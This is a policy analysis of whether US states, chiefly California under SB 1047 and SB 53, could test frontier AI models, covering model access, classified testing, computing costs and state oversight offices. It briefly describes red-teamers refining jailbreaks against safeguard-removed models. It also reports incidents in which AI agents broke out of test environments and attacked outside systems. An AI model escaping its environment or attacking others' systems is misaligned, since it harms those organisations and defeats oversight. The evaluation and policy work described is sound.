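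In 2024 the federal institute had a small lead in testing skill, and a determined state could have closed most of it for cyber and software tests. By 2026 a state would have been competing with testers who had private benchmarks and staff used to each other's tools. Britain's testers could spend five months on one simulated network, though California could still have hired security companies to build one. For biological weapons it would have needed scientists willing to run laboratory studies as well as write questions, and for nuclear weapons it would have had to ask the Department of Energy.

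## Access to models and to secret knowledge

The US AI Safety Institute could test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release only because Anthropic and OpenAI let it. On 29 August 2024, the day of the California Senate's last vote on SB 1047, the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. It would also work with the companies to research how to measure and reduce risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

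NIST's announcement doesn't specify how long the testers would have, in what form they would get a model, or whether a company had to wait for their findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. A developer could therefore have refused to hand over its next model, though with some embarrassment. Kelly had said at CSIS four weeks before the announcement that all the leading developers had committed to working with her on tests, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed when it was made. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed 20 months later, in May 2026.

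The US institute had no legal right to the models and had to ask developers for access, so California could have asked too. Britain had already done so successfully. FedScoop reports that the British institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, two months before Anthropic signed an agreement with the US institute.

OpenAI would probably have refused California access to its models. SC Magazine reports that on the day of the announcement its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for pre-release testing to happen "at the national level". The Frontier Model Division would also have been an awkward partner for any developer because its duties included advising the Attorney General on possible violations. Few company lawyers would want to share an unreleased model with an office that might help sue the company. Developers could trust the federal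 institute more easily, partly because it had no power to punish them.

### Four levels of access

An official who sees only documents can notice a missing test or a poor method, but has to take the results on trust.

The official can check some results by using the model through the same website or software connection as customers, but the model's safeguards limit what these tests can show. If a model refuses the 40 most dangerous of 100 questions, its score on the other 60 doesn't show whether it could have answered those 40, which are the ones the tester cares about.

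A version with its safeguards removed solves this problem, because it will at least attempt every question. It also helps with testing the safeguards. Anthropic gave American and British government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an undefended model and then refine it against stronger defences. The company also shared its list of known weaknesses and let testers see the scores from its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests. Testers can tell from these scores how close an attempt came to getting through, which ordinary users have to guess.

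The deepest access is to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. A tester who has the weights can retrain the model, study its internal workings, and run it on computers the developer can't see. Running it out of the developer's sight matters most for secret tests, because a question about weapon design may itself reveal a secret, and a tester can't safely type it into a company's website.

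### What California could demand

Under the June text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, each developer would have had to send the division its safety and security protocol, and any changes to it within 10 business days. Developers would also have had to submit a certificate of compliance every year, the first within 30 days of a model's release, and report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights, a serious failure of its controls, and a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm. The division could also have asked the operators of large computing clusters for records of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

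The federal institute had no right to any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security was to collect reports on large training runs, including the results of the companies' own safety tests. When Allen asked Kelly whether companies would also have to report incidents, she said the bureau had not finished its rules.

Two clauses in the spring version of the bill came closest to giving California access to the models. One required a developer to include in its yearly certificate any other information that the division determined was "useful to accomplishing the purposes" of the reporting rule. The other required the developer's protocol to meet criteria that the division set in guidance. The division might have used the second clause to require developers to give outside testers access. That would have been a stretch, since neither clause mentioned access to a model, and a court could easily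 have read "information" to mean reports and test results. Legislators deleted both clauses in June.

The June, July and final texts gave the state no right to run an unreleased model or to obtain its weights. After release, state officials could have bought access like any other customer. The June text would have made this a little easier by requiring developers who sold access to publish their prices and barring them from unlawful discrimination in choosing customers. The final text dropped that rule.

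The June text gave the state no right to test a model, but it let the Attorney General ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. A lawsuit might have given the state access to the model, since a judge can order a company to produce evidence, possibly including supervised use of the model. But by then the harm would have happened or been close, which is too late for a pre-deployment evaluation.

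Under the final text of the California bill, the Attorney General would have received redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report and could have demanded the full versions. Both documents would have been exempt from the state's public records law. But the bill gave the Attorney General no express right to see the detailed test records that developers would have had to keep. The bill's main duties also would not have applied to a product where those duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so a company testing models for a federal agency might have had grounds to withhold some material.

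The bill's most plausible route to model access was through private auditors, because they had a right to unredacted materials "as necessary" for their work. An auditor could have argued that judging a company's tests required rerunning some of them, and the Government Operations Agency could have written that requirement into its binding rules for audits. Developers would surely have fought such a rule.

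| Level of access | Division (June and July 2024) | Attorney General (final text) | Federal institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | By law | By law | Whatever developers share |
| Ordinary use | After release, as a customer | After release, as a customer | Before and after release, by agreement |
| Safeguards removed | Only if the developer agreed | Only if the developer agreed | By agreement, at least since 2025 |
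| Weights | Openly released models | Openly released models | Openly released models; terms for others not public |

The institute was clearly in a better position to test models. Its agreements also produced information that a law might not have, such as Anthropic's list of its own weaknesses, because companies under legal compulsion tend to hand over little beyond what the statute names. California's advantage was that its rights applied to every developer of a covered model, including any that did not want to work with the government.

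### The classified side

The federal government's most secret testing began outside the institute. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts tried to get the model to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. A copy of the model presumably had to run on computers approved for secrets, but the testers may not have been able to inspect or change its weights.

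In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which the White House (2024) published without its classified annex. According to Lawfare, the memorandum assigned specialist testing for cyber threats to the National Security Agency, for nuclear and radiological threats to the Energy Department, and for chemical and biological threats to the Department of Homeland Security. The AI Safety Institute would be the main contact for developers and would run its own voluntary tests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. These tests were to be unclassified, according to AIP, which reports on science policy.

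Testing AI models for nuclear risks was the furthest along. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* says that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would lead this testing for the whole government. NNSA had 120 days to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically, working with the AI Safety Institute and the NSA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The R Street Institute, a think tank, says that the Energy Department also had to maintain both classified and unclassified testing facilities and be able to transfer models securely.

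Secret testing for biological weapons was at a much earlier stage. According to a summary by Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security (2024), the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified evaluations. The roadmap was to set the evaluations' scope and priority and include safeguards against their being mistaken for work on offensive weapons. The deadline fell in May 2025, four months into the next presidency. When OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that federal agencies should handle these risks, the government seems to have had no general plan for secret biology tests.

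In November 2024, the institute brought the agencies together in a taskforce it chaired, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Members would work together to develop new tests and stage test attacks on models, in fields from nuclear security to conventional weapons. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

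This arrangement suits how the knowledge is divided between specialists. An AI engineer can get a model's best answer about a pathogen but may not know whether the answer would work. A weapons scientist may be able to judge the answer but may give up after the model's first refusal.

By 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, had agreements that supported testing in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from other agencies could take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

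### Does testing for weapons risks require a security clearance?

A state evaluator could check whether a model explains reactor physics correctly, but it largely could not check whether the model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, because the knowledge needed to judge that is secret.

The claim is much weaker for biology and chemistry. The institute's own role there was unclassified, and California could have run the same public biology test that the institute used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could also have paid for a study of whether a model makes beginners more capable, in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory procedures and half of the volunteers get the model's help. The study would have required a suitable laboratory and careful ethical review, but no security clearance. Cyber tests depend even less on secrets, because researchers can build a simulated network from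 published weaknesses.

Testing safeguards may be the easiest kind of evaluation for a state. An official with an ordinary account could try publicly known jailbreaks on a released model, as the federal institute did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the model gives detailed help with something its developer promised to block, the official can report the failure without knowing whether the help would work.

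Secret knowledge matters most when a test finds no danger. A tester without it might raise an alarm over instructions that specialists know are useless. A worse mistake would be to overlook a dull-looking remark that solves the step where most weapon-makers fail. A state's finding that a model's safeguards are weak could therefore deserve attention, while its finding that a model is no help with weapons would deserve much less.

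Some state officials can also get clearances, which the Department of Homeland Security sponsors mostly for counter-terrorism and protecting infrastructure. The weapons expert on the Board of Frontier Models in SB 1047's final version might well have held one from an earlier federal job. But a clearance lets someone read particular secrets only when the agency that holds them agrees, and the expert couldn't have repeated them to uncleared colleagues or put them in a public report.

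Federal agencies can sometimes rewrite secret knowledge in a form that others may use. After a year of testing Claude, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and they used it to build a classifier. A state evaluator could use a similar list to check whether a company's classifier catches worrying conversations, but not to measure how much knowledge of nuclear weapons a model contains.

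It would be simpler for a federal agency to tell the state only whether a model had passed. State officials could then compare that result with the developer's own report. But a state law can't oblige a federal agency to share anything, and the final text of SB 1047 contained no such requirement.

### Access under Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", a category unrelated to SB 1047's covered models. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those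 partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The agencies in charge must consult NIST's director, among other officials.

In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the framework was complete. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that it was still unpublished in mid-October and asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently doesn't stop all such sharing, since the British institute reported in December on tests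 of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off.

Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system, despite the order's wording. A developer that sells to the government, or wants officials to accept its choice of partners, might find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. Because the terms are unpublished, outsiders can't tell how free companies are to decline. In 2024, it was fairly clear that they could.

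Secrecy also makes the tests hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, act as independent assessors. California couldn't easily hire these centres for its tests, because their agreements with federal sponsors restrict outside work.

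The order directs Homeland Security to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A state could use such a model to look for weaknesses in its own computer systems, and its staff would learn something about the model's abilities. But that is ordinary defensive use, and the order gives states no right to the NSA's test results.

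States may also learn less from the federal institute than they once could. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June 2026 that a White House directive had curbed CAISI, which had been sharing information about models' capabilities with the public. In 2024 a California official could read the institute's reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, including their scores and admitted weaknesses. To learn how a new model scored on the NSA's benchmark, an official would probably have to ask the developer, and the framework may forbid the developer to answer.

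## CalCompute and the computing power that testing needs

Evaluators also need computing power. CalCompute, the public cluster planned in SB 1047, might have supplied some, but legislators never fixed its size, and no version of the plan mentioned testing frontier models. A small cluster would still have been powerful enough for many of the tests that governments were running in 2024, if developers had allowed their models to run on it.

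### From consultants to a planning group

Under the June 2024 text, the Department of Technology would have hired consultants to plan CalCompute. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, their first task was to study how to deploy large AI models safely and securely. They would have compared the computing power and prices of commercial cloud providers and recommended the "scope of CalCompute", which presumably included its size. They would also have assessed what computing power California could use in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. This assessment was the closest the text came to giving state officials their own use for the cluster.

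Wiener promised the committee he would work on placing CalCompute in the state's university system. In the final text, the California Legislature replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium, which was to place the cluster within the University of California if it could. CalCompute would be a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to run it and help people use it. The consortium had to report by January 2026 on what the cluster would cost, who would run it and how to choose its users. But it could start work only if a state budget funded it.

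The minimum aims no longer included the study of safe deployment. The two that remained were research that benefits the public and wider access to computing power, and the bill's opening findings listed academic researchers and startups among those who should have that access. State evaluators could presumably have applied too, but nothing gave them priority, and an evaluator with two weeks to test an unreleased model can't wait in line behind research projects.

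The bill defined a "computing cluster" as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, but only to decide which operators had to check their customers' identities, not to set a target for CalCompute. A cluster that size would need about 130,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were widely used for AI in 2024.

The only separate cost estimate for CalCompute, from August 2024, was $7.4 million a year after the first year. If the state had spent it all on renting H100 chips at an assumed $2.50 an hour each, it could have kept about 340 running all year. Spending on staff and consultants would have reduced that number. New York is spending far more on Empire AI, a university computing project. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for California's cluster, lists that project at $400 million.

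### How much computing a test takes

When a model reads or writes a token, the computer multiplies each parameter in use by another number and adds the result to a running total. (A model's parameters are its weights.) That comes to about two operations per active parameter per token. If a test runs a billion tokens through a model with a trillion active parameters, it takes

2 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^21 operations.

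SB 1047's training threshold of 10^26 operations is 50,000 times higher. Most of the difference comes from the amount of text, because developers train large models on trillions of tokens. Training also takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer has to work backwards through the model to adjust its parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^26 operations could train the same model on about 17 trillion tokens.

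The estimate for the test is rough. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so the figure of a trillion active parameters is a guess. The estimate counts only active parameters because many models use a fraction of their parameters for any one token. It leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and can be substantial for an agent that keeps a long record of its actions. It also assumes that the computer saves its intermediate results. Otherwise, the computer would have to process the whole record again at every step, which could take many times more computation.

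One test can realistically use a billion tokens. The British institute ran ten attempts at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens each. Evaluators need repeated attempts because a model that can do something may not do it every time.

The table shows how repeated runs add up. It uses the coalition's estimate that 5,000 H100 chips can perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second. It assumes that they reach a tenth of that speed in practice, because chips producing text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The smaller cluster has 64 chips because the whole model has to fit in memory, including the parameters it isn't using. A model with four trillion parameters in total, stored at one byte each, would fill 50 chips with 80 gigabytes each, leaving some room for the text on the other 14.

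| Testing | Tokens | Operations | Fraction of 10^26 | Time on 64 chips | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 100 million tokens | 10^8 | 2 × 10^20 | 1/500,000 | 11.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Ten such attempts | 10^9 | 2 × 10^21 | 1/50,000 | 5 days | 1.5 hours |
| Ten attempts of a billion tokens | 10^10 | 2 × 10^22 | 1/5,000 | 7 weeks | 15 hours |
| A hundred tests of that length | 10^12 | 2 × 10^24 | 1/50 | 13 years | 2 months |

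At the assumed rental price, ten attempts of 100 million tokens would cost about $18,000 on the smaller cluster, which California could easily have afforded. But an office that tested several versions of each model for several dangers, with older models for comparison, could need a hundred long tests, and finishing them in two weeks would take about 22,000 chips. Extra chips can't shorten a single attempt by much, because an agent has to complete one step before it starts the next.

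Some tests also need computers for more than running the model being tested. A simulated company network runs on ordinary servers, which are cheap. If the task is to improve another AI model, the evaluator needs AI chips for that second model.

### Whose computers run the model

An evaluator who uses a model through its developer's service needs no public cluster, because the developer supplies the chips. This is usually cheaper, since the developer keeps its chips busy with requests from many customers at once. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Newsom announced a contract giving California's agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. State officials could use it to try known jailbreaks if the contract allows such tests.

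The state would have needed a closed model's weights to run it on CalCompute, and developers did not have to hand them over. The bill's final text also gave developers a good reason to refuse. It required them, before training a covered model, to protect it against unauthorised access, including by well-funded and highly skilled attackers. A company's lawyers would have found that hard to reconcile with copying the model to a university cluster that students and startups also used. A thief could copy a four-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in just over five minutes.

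The university could have set aside a locked section of the cluster for testing, with its own staff and no connection to the internet. That would have required money and security expertise, and the developer would still have had to agree.

CalCompute would have been most useful for testing models that anyone can download. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fit on 11 H100s at two bytes each, with a few more chips for working memory, so a cluster of 340 could have run many copies. State evaluators could have fine-tuned some of those copies to find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards. This is the main worry about open models, and evaluators can't settle it by testing through an ordinary account.

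California's universities already had some shared computing power of this kind. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) reports that CENIC AIR, a network it operates with the nonprofit CENIC, had 1,044 graphics chips in March 2026. They were spread over more than 20 campuses, an average of at most about 50 per campus. Because chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly, this arrangement suits many small experiments better than one very large model. But it suggests that researchers in the state could have tested some open models without waiting for CalCompute.

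### The federal government's machines

The US AI Safety Institute can't have owned a large cluster either. Its entire allocation for 2024 was up to $10 million, which would have bought at most 400 H100 GPUs at an assumed $25,000 each, with nothing left for staff or electricity. It presumably tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the developers' computers.

Other parts of the federal government had far more computing power. The National Science Foundation runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. The UC CalCompute Coalition estimates the pilot's capacity at 5,000 chips, the figure in the table, and considers this too little for the country's research needs. The coalition has an interest in saying so, but its own figures support the claim, at least for training. All 5,000 chips running at their theoretical top speed would need about ten months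 to perform the 10^26 operations in SB 1047's threshold.

The 5,000 federal chips would be plenty for testing if an evaluator could use them all for a few days, but researchers across the country share them. Californian academics can apply too, so a Berkeley professor might have tested an open model on federal chips while the state was still planning its own.

The Energy Department's supercomputers are much larger. Outside researchers can compete for time on one of them, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, through an annual program called INCITE. That is far too slow for a pre-deployment evaluation, but federal agencies can make their own arrangements with the department. In November 2024, the department's El Capitan replaced Frontier as the world's fastest supercomputer. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore in California, but it is used mainly for nuclear weapons research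 and the state has no right to use it. Both machines use AMD chips, so testers might have to adapt software that a developer wrote for Nvidia chips.

Security probably matters more here than speed. The national laboratories have long kept weapons secrets on their computers, and in a 2024 memorandum President Biden told the Energy Department to prepare for secure transfers of models. A developer that refused to copy its weights to a university cluster might agree to put them on a laboratory's isolated machine. The federal government therefore had an advantage in computing power, but this advantage depended on the institute's partners and mattered most for secret tests or tests that required the weights.

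### CalCompute in SB 53

Legislators revived the plan in SB 53, which became law in 2025. The consortium again has 14 seats. According to the California Governor's Office's *Legislative Appointments* (2025), the head of the Government Operations Agency fills eight of them, four with researchers and four with experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly chooses three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee chooses three people from groups such as consumer advocates. The report is now due by 1 January 2027, and the consortium will then dissolve.

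The Government Operations Agency estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million, mostly for contractors because the deadline was close. It could not break the figure down for the California Assembly Appropriations Committee, whose analysts thought the cost might be between the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and the low millions. They described the University of California's cost of running the cluster, whose size had not been specified, as "unknown but potentially significant".

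As in SB 1047, the CalCompute provisions take effect only if a budget includes money for them, and apparently none has. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from 23 April, lists a request for money to carry out SB 53, but the request is for the Department of Technology to get one manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants. The Government Operations Agency's items include $4 million for a programme that gives teaching grants to college faculty, but nothing for CalCompute. CalCompute was still missing from the agency's items when the committee prepared its votes on 28 May.

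The official consortium has apparently never met. The entry dated 29 December 2025 in the Governor's Office's list names nobody chosen by the Speaker or the Senate. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition was still collecting nominations and explained that nobody could be appointed without an appropriation.

Volunteers then started on the work themselves. Daniel Romo, who directs the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, told StateScoop that the state had left the initiative out of its budget in May, and that his organisation formed the consortium with the Government Operations Agency's "blessing". The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities. On the fundraising site Manifund, the group says that it is not a government agency and asks for money to finish its report, which it says is due to the Legislature.

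The group plans to publish by 1 January, but the legal duty to report probably hasn't begun, because the funding never came. The state's listing for the document, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed nothing filed as of August 2026. Legislators can read the volunteers' findings like any other submission. Romo's group is mapping which institutions in California have computing power and who still needs it. A state evaluator could use the map to find spare chips, though the group's main concern is access for universities, nonprofits and communities.

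On 16 November 2026, according to StateScoop, the Government Operations Agency recommended that CalCompute be a publicly owned and operated cluster where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. Romo supports the idea but called AI safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what his group wants from public computing. The proposal would give outside researchers the chips they lack, but they would still need the developer's permission to run the weights of closed models.

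The agency would pay for the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI companies. To raise $7.4 million a year, the 2024 estimate, a 10 percent surcharge would require $74 million in annual fees. If the checks were voluntary, only developers that chose to be checked would pay the surcharge, which would give the others another reason to decline.

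## How states oversee developers without testing their models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. All three leave testing to developers, though Illinois will also require private audits from 2028. The laws resemble Anthropic's proposal of July 2024, in which companies would publish their own safety plans and the state would step in if a company ignored its plan or lied about it. They provide the best evidence so far on whether a state can be useful without its own testers, but that evidence is limited because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the other two laws start in 2027.

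### Three offices in California

In his veto message, Newsom praised the federal institute's guidance on national security risks, which suggests he expected much of the technical expertise to come from Washington. He then convened a working group of AI experts, who recommended in a draft that an independent third party evaluate models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the approach of the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). His office described this approach as "trust, but verify" in its announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

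*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

The law gives state bodies few means of checking developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the fullest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took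 part.

| Office | What it receives | What the law tells it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of the risks of using models inside the company, normally every three months | Review developers' incident reports and, from 2027, summarise them yearly without names |
| Attorney General | Reports from whistleblowers | Summarise them yearly without names, from 2027; only this office can sue for penalties |
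| Department of Technology | Nothing from developers | Advise the Legislature yearly, from 2027, on which models and developers the law should cover |

No office has to read the frameworks or the reports that accompany new models. The Attorney General can sue if a required document is missing, or if a developer makes a materially false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply by promising weak tests and running them. The Frontier Model Division, by contrast, would have reviewed every developer's yearly report.

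Developers can also black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the law gives none of the three offices an express right to see them.

A new regulator would have had little to do, because it would have had no standards to write or auditors to supervise. Legislators gave the remaining tasks to offices that already did similar work. The Office of Emergency Services takes reports of many kinds of emergency and runs the state's cybersecurity centre. The Attorney General had a whistleblower hotline, and the Department of Technology kept an inventory of the state's own high-risk automated systems.

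Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required more expertise. According to the committee, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removing the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

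### The first year of SB 53

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had apparently not disclosed by early December 2026 how many incident reports it had received. The law calls for its first yearly summary in January 2027, and in August 2026 its *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing about AI incidents. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, a limit on transparency that CalMatters (2025) described shortly before the law took effect.

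The office may have received very few incident reports, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The only incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

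These definitions left out much of what alarmed the public in 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' websites and systems. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also found no attempt at concealment in four break-ins by its models. Anthropic therefore probably did not have to report those four to California under SB 53.

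Legislators created this gap when they limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. State testers would not have closed it, because the gap was in what California required developers to report.

In an order of 18 September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked how to require outside safety evaluators, independent verification of companies' frameworks, and a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted developers to at least disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law doesn't list this among the subjects a framework must cover.

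California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in autumn 2026 after a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would not otherwise publish, so a state can learn a lot about a developer without testing its models. But a subpoena is an early step in an investigation, and an attorney general can issue one under many laws besides SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

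There is little evidence about whether state officials could judge what developers sent them. The Office of Emergency Services has hired at least one person who knows the field, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at the University of Oxford. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the report's writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. The eight Justice Department posts planned for SB 53 were mainly for lawyers and analysts.

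California's Department of Technology has had trouble with self-reporting in another field. State agencies tell it each year which "high-risk" automated decision systems they use. They reported none in 2025 and six a year later, including some they had failed to report the first time (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). The agencies may have misunderstood the definition, and they are not AI companies. But they gave the department a wrong answer even though they were part of the same government and had no commercial reason to misreport.

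### A compliance office in New York

New York's RAISE Act gives more of the work to one office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

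Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and its DIGIT office can write rules, which California's Office of Emergency Services has almost no power to do. DIGIT could therefore ask for better information over time, if its staff know enough to recognize what is missing.

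Large developers must also register with DIGIT, which opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk says DIGIT shares enforcement with the state's Attorney General, Letitia James. On 17 November, James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

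Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says that large developers will share DIGIT's costs through yearly fees. SB 1047 would have funded the Frontier Model Division in a similar way, and DIGIT may have the same problem of depending on very few companies. DIGIT's yearly reports on AI safety begin in 2028.

DIGIT made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026, about three months before the law was due to take effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance and had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He was a sensible first choice because the office had to start by registering companies and collecting documents, and a compliance lawyer can tell whether a filing is late or incomplete and whether a company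 has broken a promise. But developers must also file assessments of catastrophic risk every quarter, and DIGIT will need someone who has tested models to judge those assessments.

Small offices could help one another by comparing the reports they receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. California's law lets its officials send incident reports to the federal government and to "appropriate state agencies", but it isn't clear that this includes other states' agencies.

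These offices may soon lose their powers. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Private auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years after those in the final text of SB 1047 would have begun, so there are no results to judge yet.

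Illinois will require an auditor to examine what a developer has done, which SB 53 does not require of anyone in California. But how much the auditor finds will depend on what the law and the client allow the auditor to examine. An auditor limited to checking the company's own promises could confirm that it ran every test it had promised, but would not assess whether those were the right tests.

California has since passed two laws on private checks of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess models for safety and risk, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises both laws. In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms,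 according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

A state that licenses auditors still needs a few people who can recognise a weak one. If nobody can, a licence could do harm by giving a weak firm's reports undeserved official approval.

### What a reviewer can miss

A developer can run a test honestly, document it well and still get a misleading result. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, finished the British cyber range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate was 30 percent and each attempt was independent, a developer that tried once would have had a 70 percent chance of recording a failure. With ten attempts, the chance of recording only failures would have been 0.7^10, or about 3 percent.

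A developer whose framework promised a single attempt could therefore publish a truthful report that its model had failed, and the Attorney General would have no case. An experienced reader who saw the number of attempts would know that the result meant little. A paper review can catch this mistake if the developer discloses enough and somebody competent reads it.

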